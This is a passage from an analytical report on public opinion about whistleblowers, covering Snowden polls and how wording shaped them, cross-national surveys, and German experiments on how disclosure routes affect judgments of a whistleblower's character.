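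A 1971 poll suggests that the age gap in opinions of Snowden reflects youth rather than the views of one generation. That year, newspapers published the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of US involvement in Vietnam. *NSA coverage wins Pulitzer, but Americans remain divided on Snowden leaks* (Motel, 2014) cites a Gallup poll of people who had heard of the articles. Of those under 30, 66 percent thought the newspapers had done the right thing, compared with 49 percent of those aged 50 and over. The young adults of 1971 were between 60 and 71 when Snowden came forward, in the age groups that judged him most harshly. Many of them may have grown more cautious with age. They may also have judged the two cases differently because the Pentagon Papers concerned past events and Gallup asked about the newspapers, not the leaker.

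### Party

Republicans and Democrats gave almost identical answers about Snowden in a June 2013 Pew poll. Forty-nine percent of Republicans and 50 percent of Democrats said the leak served the public interest, and 59 percent of each wanted a criminal case against him. The surveillance had continued under presidents of both parties, so the leak did not clearly help either side, unlike Vindman's later testimony about Trump.

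Opinion was divided within each party. Republicans and Republican-leaning people who agreed with the Tea Party, a conservative movement that wanted a smaller federal government, viewed the leak much more favorably than the rest did. Liberal Democrats also differed from moderate and conservative Democrats.

| June 2013, Pew Research Center | Leak served / harmed public interest (%) | For / against a criminal case (%) | Approved / disapproved of the surveillance (%) |
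|---|---|---|---|
| Tea Party Republicans | 56 / 39 | 48 / 45 | 29 / 65 |
| Other Republicans | 42 / 51 | 61 / 32 | 50 / 46 |
| Liberal Democrats | 57 / 38 | 51 / 42 | 52 / 45 |
| Other Democrats | 45 / 48 | 60 / 33 | 61 / 36 |

The Christian Science Monitor's *Edward Snowden a hero to many young Americans, poll suggests* attributes the agreement between the Tea Party and liberals to a shared love of freedom. This explanation fits Tea Party supporters, who rejected the surveillance by more than two to one, better than it fits liberal Democrats, about half of whom approved of it. Many liberal Democrats apparently thought the public should know about a program they were willing to accept.

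The split among Republicans persisted. Pew Research Center's *Snowden leaks seen as harming the public interest* (2013) describes a poll from that autumn in which Tea Party Republicans were almost evenly divided, while other Republicans saw harm by 61 to 30 percent. In January 2014, Tea Party Republicans again saw more benefit than harm, by 53 to 39 percent, while other Republicans were slightly more likely to see harm.

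Party had a much larger effect on opinions of the surveillance itself. In 2013, 68 percent of Republicans told Pew they would feel that the government had violated their privacy if they knew it had collected their data, up from 28 percent when Gallup asked a similar question in 2006. The share of Democrats fell from 77 to 53 percent. The most likely reason is that a Republican was president in 2006 and a Democrat in 2013. These changes did not produce a party gap over the leaker, but by 2019 a gap had opened on prosecution, which 54 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats favored in YouGov's April poll.

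### Approving of the leak and wanting a prosecution

Quinnipiac published no result on prosecution with its "whistle-blower" figure, so the finding that most Americans considered Snowden a whistleblower and also wanted him prosecuted comes from comparing separate polls. The TIME poll is better evidence that people held both views, because the same respondents answered both questions.

Even there, the two majorities could be largely different people. The 54 percent who approved of the leak and the 53 percent who wanted a prosecution add up to 107 percent, so at least 7 percent of respondents held both views. The true share was probably much higher. If everyone who had no opinion of the leak also had none on prosecution, the share was at least 23 percent. Pew's January 2014 poll can't show how many people held both views, because Pew asked each half of the sample only one of the two questions.

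A respondent can consistently call someone a "whistle-blower", say that the disclosure "served the public interest", and support a criminal case. The first describes the person, the second describes the effect of the disclosure, and the third concerns the law. In one CBS News poll, 40 percent said that making the program public had been good for the country, but only 31 percent approved of what Snowden did. At least 9 percent of respondents must therefore have welcomed the result without approving of the act.

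In November 2013, ABC News' *Many View NSA Intrusions as Unjustified* (2013) reported that views on charging Snowden depended more on whether people thought he had damaged US security than on their concern for privacy. Pew found in January 2014 that even people who disapproved of the surveillance were split on prosecuting him, with 45 percent in favor and 43 percent against. Among those who approved of it, 70 percent were in favor.

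Respect for the law may be another reason, although these polls did not ask people to explain their answers. In Waytz and colleagues' theory, fairness means holding everyone to the same rules. Someone who values fairness could therefore want both the NSA exposed and Snowden to face a court like anyone else. People can also support a criminal case without believing that he is guilty or deserves a long sentence.

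Whether people believed Snowden's claims is a separate question, which Pew's June 2013 poll measured only roughly. In that poll, 54 percent thought the government had probably collected data about their own calls and messages, but a person could accept Snowden's account and still assume that the NSA had no interest in them. The dispute over Snowden was largely about whether the surveillance was wrong and whether the public should have learned of it. None of the results above measure how many respondents would have leaked the documents themselves.

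### How the wording changed the results

The South China Morning Post's *One in 3 Americans see NSA leaker Edward Snowden as 'patriot'* quotes Snowden telling a Hong Kong newspaper in June 2013, "I'm neither traitor nor hero. I'm an American." Respondents who agreed with him had no good answer to Quinnipiac's question, although the phrase "more of" allowed for a slight leaning. Other pollsters allowed a wider range of answers.

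In a poll for Reuters, the polling company Ipsos (2013) asked 645 Americans whether Snowden was "a patriot or a traitor" and recorded "don't know" as a third answer. Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2013) describes a poll of 1,000 adults that asked whether he was a hero or a traitor. The full question, which Rasmussen Reports (2013) published for a repeat of the poll in July, also let people answer that he was somewhere in between or that it was too early to tell. CBS News asked people for a word of their own instead of offering labels.

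| Words offered | Poll | Favorable word (%) | "Traitor" (%) | All other answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Whistle-blower" or "traitor" | Quinnipiac University, June 28–July 8, 2013 | 55 | 34 | 11 |
| "Patriot" or "traitor" | Ipsos, June 11–12, 2013 | 31 | 23 | 46 |
| "Hero", "traitor" or a middle option | Rasmussen Reports, June 17–18, 2013 | 12 | 21 | 67 |
| Respondent's own word | Dutton and colleagues, January 17–21, 2014 | 10 ("brave", "hero", "patriot" and similar) | Nearly 25 (including similar words) | About 65 |

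The share who chose the favorable word ranged from 10 to 55 percent, while the share who chose "traitor" ranged only from 21 to 34 percent. Between a fifth and a quarter of Americans apparently held a firmly hostile view that they would express under almost any wording. Praise depended much more on how strong the word was. Choosing "whistle-blower" requires less admiration than choosing "patriot" or "hero", and many who picked it may only have been rejecting "traitor". Quinnipiac's 55 percent is therefore weak evidence that most voters saw Snowden as a hero.

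Timing cannot explain this pattern, because support for Snowden was, if anything, falling between the Ipsos poll and Quinnipiac's first poll, yet Quinnipiac found much more support than Ipsos did. China Daily's *More Americans see Snowden as patriot* (2013) describes a fall within a week in late June. The Huffington Post and YouGov found a similar decline by early July, when 33 percent said he had done the right thing and 38 percent the wrong thing, according to Reason's *More Americans Now Think Edward Snowden Did The Wrong Thing* (2013).

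The YouGov poll and Quinnipiac's first poll took place at about the same time, yet Snowden's critics were slightly ahead in YouGov's, while his supporters were ahead by 21 points in Quinnipiac's. The results differed partly because 29 percent of YouGov's respondents were unsure, compared with 11 percent of Quinnipiac's. But even among those with an opinion, 62 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents were favorable, against 46 percent of YouGov's. The wording probably mattered too. In its later polls, at least, YouGov called the material "top-secret", whereas Quinnipiac did not mention that it was secret. Quinnipiac also interviewed registered voters by telephone, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

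Answers about punishment were just as sensitive to wording. In polls taken within two days of each other, 53 percent of TIME's respondents wanted a prosecution, but only 25 percent of Ipsos's did. Ipsos had asked about a harsher proposal, prosecuting Snowden "to the full extent of the law", and 40 percent of its respondents said they did not know. Naming him seems to have made little difference, because Pew's result on prosecution hardly changed when it replaced "the person responsible" with his name in January 2014.

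Pew and CBS News polled during the same week in January, which allows another check on the effect of wording. Forty-five percent of respondents answered favorably when Pew asked about the public interest, compared with 40 percent when CBS News asked about the effect on the country and 31 percent when it asked about Snowden's actions. Answers were similar on the two questions about effects and much more critical on the question about what he did.

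In other cases, wording and timing are hard to separate. Pew's poll in autumn 2013 was its worst for Snowden, with 34 percent saying the leaks served the public interest and 55 percent saying they harmed it. Pew Research Center's *January 2014 Political Survey* (2014) notes that this question followed a series on foreign policy and terrorism, which could have made people think about danger. The quick recovery to 45 percent in January fits that explanation, but news during the autumn could also have temporarily lowered support.

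The WikiLeaks polls of late 2010 show the effect of loaded wording more plainly. When Pew asked a neutral question, 53 percent saw harm. *WikiLeaks Prosecution Warranted* (2010) reports that 70 percent told the Marist Poll in the same month that WikiLeaks was doing more harm than good. Marist had described the harm as "allowing enemies of the U.S. to see confidential and secret information". Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2010) reports that 51 percent of likely voters said yes when asked whether the leak was an act of treason. A yes-or-no question about treason gives people no milder way to express disapproval.

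All these comparisons involve different samples, and usually several differences in wording at once. An experiment could isolate the effect of a label by asking random groups the same question about "the leaker", "the whistleblower" or "the snitch". A Pew experiment from July 2013, described in *Government Surveillance*, randomly varied the description of the surveillance but not the label for Snowden. Mentioning that courts had approved the data collection had a large effect on support for it. This makes it plausible that labels affect opinions of the leaker, but the experiment did not test that.

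### The labels journalists chose

The Associated Press, whose style guide many journalists follow, told its writers not to call Snowden or Manning a whistle-blower on their own authority. It reasoned, as quoted in TIME's *The Edward Snowden Name Game* (2013), that a whistle-blower exposes wrongdoing and does not merely assert it, and that people disagreed strongly about whether what had been revealed was wrongdoing. By that standard, calling Snowden a whistle-blower means taking a side on whether the NSA did wrong. Near and Miceli's definition also depends on whether the practices were wrong.

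Most outlets seem to have settled on calling Snowden a "leaker". TIME searched a news database in July 2013 and found 514 uses of "whistle-blower Edward Snowden" in total. "Leaker Edward Snowden" had appeared about as often in just the previous five days. The count is crude because it misses every article that put the label elsewhere in the sentence, and it doesn't show whether the label influenced readers. The linguist Ben Zimmer told TIME that people regard "leaker" as more neutral.

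According to Zimmer, "whistle-blower" meant roughly the same as "snitch" in the 1930s, and a critic of the union leader Jimmy Hoffa used it as an insult in 1960. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader rehabilitated the word in the 1970s because he wanted a respectable name for employees who reported fraud or negligence. Quinnipiac's respondents were therefore choosing between an accusation and a word that had become a compliment.

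The Associated Press expected public opinion to eventually help decide which label was right, but people's answers depended partly on which labels the pollsters offered.

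## Surveys of general attitudes in the United States and other countries

When pollsters ask about whistleblowers in general, approval is much higher than it was for Snowden. In the United States, Britain and Australia, more than four in five people say whistleblowers deserve support or protection. Attitudes look much less favorable in eastern Europe, but the main survey there asked people what their society accepts rather than what they themselves thought.

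### American polls and their sponsors

In September 2020, Whistleblower Network News, an online newspaper about whistleblowing, paid the Marist Poll to ask Americans three questions. Interviewers reached 1,152 adults by telephone, according to the newspaper's *Marist Survey Results*. The first question was whether there should be "stronger legal protections from harm" for federal employees "who report fraud in government programs". The newspaper's *Candidate's Position on Increased Whistleblower Protections Influences 44% of Likely Voters* (2020) reports that 86 percent agreed, including 94 percent of Democrats, 88 percent of independents and 78 percent of Republicans.

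The other two questions concerned employees who report corporate fraud. Of the 723 likely voters in the sample, 81 percent wanted Congress to prioritize stronger laws protecting these employees, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Marist Poll* (2020). When asked about a candidate who supports such laws, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of independents said they would be more likely to vote for that candidate, but only 27 percent of Republicans did. Most Republicans (62 percent) said it would make no difference.

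The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, concluded from one poll that the fight over President Trump's first impeachment had not affected support for protecting whistleblowers, even among Republicans. A single poll cannot show that support was unaffected without an earlier result for comparison. This one does show that a large majority of Republicans still supported protecting whistleblowers, though a smaller majority than among Democrats.

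The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), which campaigns against government corruption, commissioned a survey of 600 likely voters in Michigan and Ohio in 2021. POGO's *Republican Voters Also Want More Protections for Whistleblowers* reports that 85 percent of Republicans in Ohio and 82 percent in Michigan thought better protection for whistleblowers would be an effective way to prevent government corruption. These figures measure views on a policy rather than on whistleblowers themselves.

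Both sponsors wanted a favorable answer. POGO used its results to promote a bill that only two Republicans in the House of Representatives had supported. In *Exclusive Marist Poll*, Schweller (2020) quotes Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for whistleblowers and a contributing editor of Whistleblower Network News, who said the poll proved that Americans no longer see whistleblowers as "skunks at the picnic".

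Marist's method was sound, so the sponsor's interest is no reason to doubt the percentages. That interest is more relevant to the choice of questions. Marist asked whether people who report fraud should have protection, which few people would oppose, but not whether whistleblowers are honest, disloyal or often mistaken. The poll therefore does little to support Kohn's conclusion about how Americans see whistleblowers.

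### Britain and Australia

In October 2012, the University of Greenwich surveyed 2,000 British adults online. Eighty-one percent thought that people who expose serious wrongdoing deserve support, even when they have to disclose inside information to do it, and 6 percent thought that people who disclose such information deserve punishment.

The same respondents thought much less of their compatriots. Only 47 percent said that British society generally accepts speaking up about serious wrongdoing when it means revealing inside information, and 32 percent said that society finds it unacceptable. The pattern was similar in Australia, where Newspoll had used the same questionnaire a few months earlier. HR Career's *Australia not an 'anti-dobbing' culture* reports that 81 percent of 1,211 respondents supported whistleblowers, but only 53 percent thought Australian society accepted them. ("Dobbing"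 is Australian slang for informing on someone.)

One explanation is that people underestimate how much others approve, perhaps because the news often covers whistleblowers who lost their jobs. Another is that respondents exaggerated their own approval and answered more honestly when asked about other people. The surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true.

British approval also depended on who had done wrong. Seventy-one percent found it acceptable to reveal serious wrongdoing by the people in charge of an organization and 70 percent by other staff, but only 58 percent by a relative or personal friend. The share who found it "highly" acceptable fell further, from 56 percent for people in charge to 32 percent for a relative or friend. Disapproval rose only from 16 to 18 percent. People were mostly less certain about exposing a relative or friend, not more opposed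 to it, which is a milder version of the effect that Choung and Jin found among young South Koreans.

The Australia Institute, a think tank, worked with the Human Rights Law Centre, which campaigns for whistleblowers, on a more recent Australian poll. In March 2026 the institute asked 1,502 people whether whistleblowers, defined as people who report "potential wrongdoing that isn't already being addressed", make Australia better or worse. The Australia Institute's *Polling* (2026) reports that 81 percent said better, 3 percent said worse and 16 percent were unsure. In 2021, 75 percent said better.

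Differences between parties were small. Among voters for Labor, the main center-left party, 85 percent thought whistleblowers made the country better, compared with 78 percent for the conservative Coalition and 83 percent for One Nation, a right-wing populist party. Age also made little difference, though the youngest adults were slightly less favorable than the oldest (75 versus 82 percent). Young Americans' sympathy for Snowden may therefore have had more to do with his case than with a general liking for whistleblowers, although the two countries could differ.

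In the same poll, 87 percent of Australian respondents supported stronger legal protection, but the question opened with a statement that many whistleblowers suffer harassment or demotion. A smaller share, 63 percent, supported laws that would reward people who expose corporate wrongdoing.

### Europe and Central Asia

The widest comparison comes from *People and Corruption* (Pring, 2016), which reports a survey of nearly 60,000 people in 42 countries by Transparency International, an anti-corruption organization. Respondents said whether their society generally accepts it when people report corruption they have seen. This resembles the British question about society, so the table separates answers to such questions from people's own views.

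| Place and year | Survey | Own view is favorable (%) | Think society accepts reporting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020 | Marist, for Whistleblower Network News | 86 (stronger protection) | – |
| Britain, 2012 | University of Greenwich | 81 (support, not punishment) | 47 |
| Australia, 2012 | Newspoll, reported by HR Career | 81 (support, not punishment) | 53 |
| Australia, 2026 | Australia Institute | 81 (make the country better) | – |
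| Ten countries that joined the European Union before 2004, 2016 | Pring | – | 58 |
| Twelve countries that joined in 2004 or later, 2016 | Pring | – | 31 |
| Seven candidate or potential candidate countries, 2016 | Pring | – | 31 |
| Eleven other former Soviet states, 2016 | Pring | – | 27 |

Results for individual countries varied even more than these averages. About three quarters of people in France and Portugal thought their society accepted reporting corruption. In ten countries, including Hungary, Lithuania, Russia and Ukraine, between 10 and 17 percent thought so.

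Private opinion in Hungary and Lithuania could be considerably more favorable to whistleblowers than these low figures suggest if people there underestimate each other's approval, as the British may do. Wording also affects the results. More than 60 percent of Britons told Transparency International that their society accepted reporting, compared with 47 percent in 2012. The earlier question mentioned inside information, which makes the whistleblower sound more like someone breaking a confidence.

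Interviewers telephoned people in seven of the ten older member states but visited people at home in all twelve newer ones, and some people may have been more guarded in person. This difference in method cannot explain the whole gap, because interviewers also visited homes in Germany and Italy, where more than 60 percent said that society accepted reporting.

### Explanations from culture and history

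Collectivism, the tendency to see oneself first as a member of a family or other close group, could make reporting look like betrayal. Power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal power, could make it seem improper to accuse a superior. The best-known country scores for both come from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, and they match attitudes toward reporting in some countries. Sweden and Germany are individualist and have low power distance, and most people there think reporting is acceptable. Russia and Ukraine are collectivist and have high power distance, and most people there do not think it is acceptable.

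Other countries do not fit the pattern of greater acceptance in individualist countries with low power distance. Portugal scores as collectivist, with fairly high power distance, yet it was at or near the top for acceptance. Hungary scores as individualist, with lower power distance than Portugal, but was near the bottom. The Netherlands, also individualist, was only in the middle band. The British answers about friends show that closeness to the wrongdoer reduces approval, but this effect within one individualist country does not explain why countries differ.

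Memories of informers are a more specific explanation. Communist secret police recruited people to report on neighbors and colleagues, so reporting anyone to the authorities may still carry that association. Of the twelve newer European Union members in the survey, all but Cyprus spent decades under communist dictatorship, and acceptance was 27 points lower in the newer members than in the older ones. But the older members include Portugal, which had a dictatorship with a secret police and informers until 1974, and Germany, which includes the former East Germany, where the informer network was notorious. Germany's national figure could hide a difference between east and west, however.

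If memories of the dictatorship make people less accepting of whistleblowers, those who grew up after it should be more accepting than their parents. Regional averages cannot test this, and asking people about betrayal would not be enough either. The European Union's regular opinion survey, Eurobarometer, asks why people may decide not to report corruption. The European Commission's *Citizens' attitudes towards corruption in the EU in 2023* (2023) lists "No one wants to betray anyone" among the possible answers, but someone could choose it because of memories of the secret police or out of loyalty to a colleague.

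Trust in authorities may matter more than either. Where officials are corrupt, a report may achieve nothing or reach the wrongdoer's friends, and people have less reason to respect whoever makes it. Pring found that countries where people felt less able to fight corruption generally had more bribery and lower acceptance of reporting. In Hungary and Lithuania, more than a fifth of households that used public services had paid a bribe in the past year, and only about 15 percent of people thought reporting was acceptable. This explanation also fits Portugal, where bribery was rare and relatively few people thought the government was doing badly at fighting corruption.

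Italy is the main exception. More than seven in ten Italians rated their government's efforts badly, yet a large majority thought society accepted reporting. Perhaps distrust of politicians leads some people to value whistleblowers more, as the only check left. Trust still explains more of the difficult cases than the other explanations do. However, communist history, bribery and distrust overlap so much in eastern Europe that country averages cannot show how much each contributes.

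### Approval and willingness to report

None of these figures show how many people would report wrongdoing themselves. France and Portugal had the highest acceptance in Pring's survey, but at least half of respondents in both countries thought fear of the consequences was the main reason people stay silent, compared with an average of 30 percent across all 42 countries. People can evidently believe that their society approves of whistleblowers and still expect whistleblowers to suffer for reporting.

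Fear of reporting corruption also exists in countries that were never one-party communist states. In a 2017 Eurobarometer survey, respondents in Cyprus (51 percent), the Netherlands (49 percent) and Malta (41 percent) were especially likely to say that people who report corruption have no protection, according to Transparency International EU.

According to the Anti-Corruption Portal's *Eurobarometer 2026* (2026), 21 percent of European Union citizens who had experienced or witnessed corruption in the previous year reported it. In four candidate countries in the western Balkans, 15 percent did. Knowing where to report corruption cannot explain the difference, because almost the same share of people knew this in both places (45 and 46 percent).

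In Britain, far more people seem to approve of whistleblowers going to the media than would do so themselves. In the 2012 survey, 88 percent said whistleblowers should be able to use the media, half of them only as a last resort. In June 2025 YouGov asked 2,121 British adults what they would do if they witnessed wrongdoing at work. *Attitudes to Whistleblowing*, published by the whistleblower advice charity Protect, reports that 61 percent would tell a manager and 3 percent would go to the press. Some of this gap comes from the difference between the questions, because people who would tell a manager first might go to a journalist later. When asked whether they would ever talk to a journalist about a workplace issue of public interest, between 6 and 14 percent in each age group said they would, and well over a third said they might.

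*What Makes You a Whistleblower?* (Latan, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) also measured intentions. Although described as a "multi-country" study, it covers only two countries, with a sample from a large 2010 survey of US federal employees and another of 132 government employees in Indonesia. In both countries, people were more willing to report wrongdoing if they were more motivated by public service, took the wrongdoing more seriously and had received more training about whistleblowing. Confidence that their employer would protect them was significantly related to willingness only in the United States.

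Latan and colleagues attribute this difference to culture and to whistleblower law, which is weaker in Indonesia. Their estimates do not support this explanation, because the estimated effect of protection was slightly larger in Indonesia (0.12) than in the United States (0.08), though they used different statistical methods for each country. The Indonesian effect probably missed statistical significance because the sample was so small.

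In their American data, federal employees rated their likelihood of reporting a contractor at 4.41 on a scale from 1 to 5, a coworker at 4.04 and their own supervisor at 3.84. The British public, by contrast, found it just as acceptable to expose the people in charge as to expose other staff. A supervisor can punish an employee who reports them, but people judging someone else's report face no such risk.

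### From whistleblowers in general to a particular person

People can also tell a pollster that whistleblowers deserve protection without giving anything up. In the Marist poll, 78 percent of Republicans wanted stronger protection for federal employees, but only 27 percent said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported protecting corporate whistleblowers. The gap suggests that most of the 78 percent did not feel strongly about the issue. It does not prove that they were insincere, because the questions covered different employees and voters have many other concerns.

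The other reason for high approval is that general questions are usually worded as if the wrongdoing were real, which is the hardest issue to settle. Marist asked about employees "who report fraud", and the University of Greenwich asked about "serious wrongdoing". Neither asked about disputed cases, such as an employee who sees fraud where an auditor sees aggressive but lawful accounting. Respondents who approve of whistleblowers in general may therefore still doubt a particular one. The Australia Institute's definition refers to "potential wrongdoing", which leaves more room for the whistleblower to be mistaken, but most respondents probably still imagine someone who turns out to be right.

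Respondents can also imagine someone who has no grudge or political party and who exposes an organization other than the respondents' own. In a real case, they have facts or accusations to go on instead. This may be why Snowden, whom people could connect with state secrets and later with Russia, never came close to 81 percent.

Support in Australia also fell when the questions turned to real prosecutions. In the Australia Institute's *Polling* (2021), 75 percent of people said whistleblowers made the country better, but only 43 percent said too many were being prosecuted. Another 18 percent thought the number was about right, 10 percent thought it was too low, and 29 percent gave none of these answers. Much of the fall may therefore reflect ignorance of the cases rather than hostility to whistleblowers.

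Support is sometimes higher than this when a survey names the whistleblower. A 2023 survey asked Australians about Richard Boyle, who had exposed practices at the tax office, and David McBride, a former military lawyer who had leaked documents about alleged war crimes by Australian forces in Afghanistan. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Overwhelming majority of Australians support stronger whistleblower protections* reports that 71 percent wanted the government to end Boyle's prosecution and 64 percent wanted it to end McBride's.

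The wording may have helped Boyle and McBride. The Australia Institute's *Polling* (2025) shows that, at least in its 2025 poll, the institute told respondents that three independent inquiries had confirmed Boyle's concerns and that an official report had confirmed McBride's. Respondents who accepted this no longer had to decide whether to believe the two men. When people first hear about a whistleblower, they rarely have an inquiry's findings to rely on, because any inquiry usually comes later.

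## Experiments on the route: employer, regulator or press

Before any inquiry, people often know whom a whistleblower told, and in experiments this considerably changes their opinion of the whistleblower. German readers thought slightly worse of a doctor who reported false billing to the authorities than of one who reported it inside the hospital, and much worse of one who told a newspaper. Brotzeller and colleagues, who ran these experiments, attribute much of the difference to the motives readers inferred from each choice.

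### What people think a whistleblower wants

To learn which motives come to mind, Brotzeller and colleagues first asked 201 people to imagine an insurance company whose employees misled customers about the risks and benefits of its products. Another employee, Stephan, discovered this. Depending on the version, he kept quiet, told the company's compliance department, told Germany's financial regulator or told a national newspaper. Participants then explained in their own words why he had done so and what he hoped to achieve.

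Two coders who did not know the research question sorted the answers. They started with three kinds of motive from earlier research on how people explain acts such as revenge and forgiveness. A fourth, the wish to do the right thing, came from answers that fitted none of the three.

| Attributed motive | Researchers' term | Share of answers that mentioned it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| To help others | Prosocial | 52 |
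| To benefit oneself | Individualistic | 36 |
| To do the right thing | Deontic | 31 |
| To harm others | Competitive | 12 |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because many people named several motives. They also include answers from people who read that Stephan kept quiet. In that group, self-interest was the most common explanation and nobody mentioned the wish to do the right thing. In all three versions where he reported the misconduct, people mentioned helping others most often, followed by doing the right thing, self-interest and harm. The 36 percent for self-interest therefore probably overstates how often people thought a whistleblower acted from that motive.

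Wanting to help others and wanting to do the right thing can be separate motives. Someone who wants to help is thinking of the customers, while someone with a deontic motive thinks that morality demands a report, whether or not it benefits anyone. This distinction mattered in the later experiments.

### The hospital experiments

In Studies 2 and 3, participants imagined being a hospital physician. A member of their team, Dr. Schmitt, had billed a health insurer for more services than the patients received. Another colleague, Dr. Bauer, learned of this and either did nothing or told the hospital's compliance department, the responsible authorities or a national newspaper. Participants rated Bauer's motives and moral character on scales from 1 to 6. The character score averaged 16 items, such as whether Bauer was honest.

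Study 2 had 125 participants. Study 3 repeated it with 742 and was preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their predictions before collecting the data.

| What Dr. Bauer did | Character rating, Study 2 | Character rating, Study 3 | Standard deviation, Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the compliance department | 4.34 | 4.07 | 0.66 |
| Told the authorities | 4.05 | 3.87 | 0.80 |
| Told a newspaper | 3.38 | 2.83 | 1.01 |
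| Told nobody | 2.70 | 2.64 | 0.85 |

Brotzeller and colleagues predicted the order of the three routes, and both studies confirmed it, but the gaps between the routes were very unequal. In Study 3, Bauer's rating was 0.20 points lower for reporting to the authorities than to the compliance department, and a further 1.04 points lower for going to the newspaper. The statistical test of internal against external reporting grouped the authorities with the newspaper, so its result mostly reflects the low ratings for going to the newspaper. It does not show that people think much less of someone who goes to a regulator.

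The researchers had been less sure how whistleblowers would compare with someone who kept quiet, and they made predictions in both directions. On average, participants preferred the whistleblowers. But in Study 3 the doctor who told the newspaper scored only 0.19 points above the one who told nobody, which is borderline statistically significant if the four groups were about the same size. The gap was larger in Study 2, at 0.68 points, but that study had only about 30 people in each group.

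Participants also disagreed most about the doctor who went to the newspaper, as measured by the standard deviations. This is consistent with disclosure to the press dividing people more than the other routes do, although standard deviations cannot show whether participants split into two opposing groups.

All these figures measure how participants judged the whistleblower, and participants did not say whether they would have reported Schmitt themselves. The doctor's low rating for going to the newspaper is more striking because the story presented the false billing as a fact, so participants had no reason to doubt the accusation.

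### How much the motives explain

To find out why the route mattered, Brotzeller and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimated how much of the route's effect on character ratings passed through the motives participants attributed to the whistleblower.

Participants who read the newspaper version agreed less that Bauer wanted to do the right thing than those who read the authorities version, by about 1.4 points. Among participants who read the same version and rated Bauer's other motives the same, each extra point of belief in this motive went with a character rating about 0.3 points higher. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.4 points, the part of the 1.04-point gap that this motive can account for. Repeating this for each motive and subtracting the results from the gap leaves the part that the motives do not explain.

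The table converts the published estimates from Study 3 into points on the six-point scale.

| Comparison | Total difference | Through "do the right thing" | Through "harm others" | Through "help others" | Through "benefit oneself" | Not explained by motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any report, compared with silence | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Authorities or newspaper, compared with internal report | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |
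| Newspaper, compared with authorities | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.3 |

Bauer's perceived wish to do the right thing explained the largest part of the difference in every comparison. It gave whistleblowers most of their advantage over the silent doctor, though they lost some of that advantage when they went outside the hospital. Suspicion that Bauer wanted to harm others counted against every whistleblower and was strongest for the one who chose the newspaper. The perceived wish to help others explained part of the difference between routes but none of the difference between reporting and silence.

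Participants suspected the doctor who went to the newspaper of more self-interest, and those who suspected self-interest gave clearly lower character ratings (a correlation of −.51). But people who saw Bauer as selfish also tended to see a wish to harm and little wish to do right. The zeros for self-interest mean that it made no further difference once the analysis took those beliefs into account. The story mentioned no reward or other personal gain, so this result is little evidence about whistleblowers who are paid.

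Together, the route and the four motives accounted for 66 percent of the variation in character ratings. That is unusually high for research of this kind, probably in part because some of the questions asked nearly the same thing. Someone who agrees that Bauer "wanted to do the right thing" is unlikely to deny that Bauer is a moral person, and the two ratings had a correlation of .78. Brotzeller and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and expect a weaker link in real cases, where observers know more about the whistleblower.

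A more serious problem is that the direction of cause and effect is unclear. The researchers assigned the routes at random, but not the motives. Participants may have disliked Bauer for going to a newspaper and then assumed the worst about why. Or they may have thought the disclosure reckless, which lowered their opinion of both Bauer's motives and character. Either process could produce the same results as the one the researchers propose.

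An experiment would have to vary the whistleblower's motive to show how much of the penalty for going to the press it explains. Brotzeller and colleagues suggest telling some participants beforehand that the whistleblower is known as caring and others that the whistleblower is known as selfish, and combining this with the different routes. Work on self-interest makes it likely that motives have some effect of their own, but it doesn't measure their share of this penalty.

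### Who the readers were and what they were told

The researchers recruited German volunteers through university mailing lists, the website of a popular psychology magazine and, for Study 3, an online research panel. In Study 3 the average age was 49 and only 6 percent were students, so the sample was broader than those psychologists often use, though not representative of the German public. Nearly two thirds were women, but this probably matters little because men and women did not differ in their character ratings, unlike the young South Koreans in Choung and Jin's study.

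Participants also had to imagine that Bauer and Schmitt were their own colleagues, whereas most people who read about a whistleblower have no connection with the organization. Pacilli, Giovannelli and colleagues (2023), in *Heroes or traitors?*, found that people disparage whistleblowers who expose a group that matters to them and approve of those who expose a group that doesn't. Brotzeller and colleagues suspect that this is because people attribute different motives to the whistleblower, with group members noticing the harm to themselves and outsiders noticing the benefit to the victims. If so, ordinary newspaper readers would probably have judged Bauer more favorably. It is harder to guess whether the choice between a regulator and a newspaper would also have mattered less to them.

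The wording of the stories may have widened the gap. Participants read that the compliance department was responsible for making sure the hospital met its legal requirements, and that the authorities were the responsible ones. The only detail they read about the newspaper was that it circulated throughout Germany. The newspaper could obviously embarrass the hospital, but only the other two recipients had an obvious duty to deal with false billing. Some of the penalty may therefore be for telling someone who had no clear way to fix the problem.

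Above all, the stories gave no reason to skip the internal route, such as a corrupt compliance department, an earlier report that had been ignored or a danger to anyone. European Union law requires a reason of this kind to protect a disclosure to the press, so it would probably not have protected Bauer's disclosure to the newspaper. It does let people choose freely between reporting internally and reporting to an authority, and participants rated those two almost equally. Their ratings follow the law rather closely, though few of them probably had it in mind.

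Some participants may have assumed that the whistleblower had exhausted the internal process before going outside the organisation. The whistleblower charity Protect notes that people often assume this, although some whistleblowers go outside because they do not know the process or do not trust it. Participants who made that assumption would have been more lenient, so the penalty for someone known to have gone straight to the press could be even larger than 1.04 points.

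Other samples show a similar preference for internal reports. According to Richardson and McGlynn, Heumann and colleagues found in 2016 that public support for whistleblowers fell as their reports moved from internal to external recipients. They add that Brown found in 2017 that the public preferred internal reports to designated authorities over reports to outsiders such as the news media. The order in the German experiments is therefore unlikely to be specific to one hospital story.

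Richardson and McGlynn originally considered treating the route as a separate mark of heroism, then made it part of risk, on the grounds that people who report externally face greater danger. By that reasoning, reporting externally should make a whistleblower more heroic, but participants in the German studies judged the moral character of external whistleblowers less favourably. The two views are compatible if people can think someone brave and still doubt that person's principles. Brotzeller and colleagues reported only a combined character score, so their results cannot show whether participants separated the two.

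### The press as a last resort

British opinion looks far more favorable to the press than these ratings do, but most of the adults in the University of Greenwich poll of 2012 attached a condition to its use:

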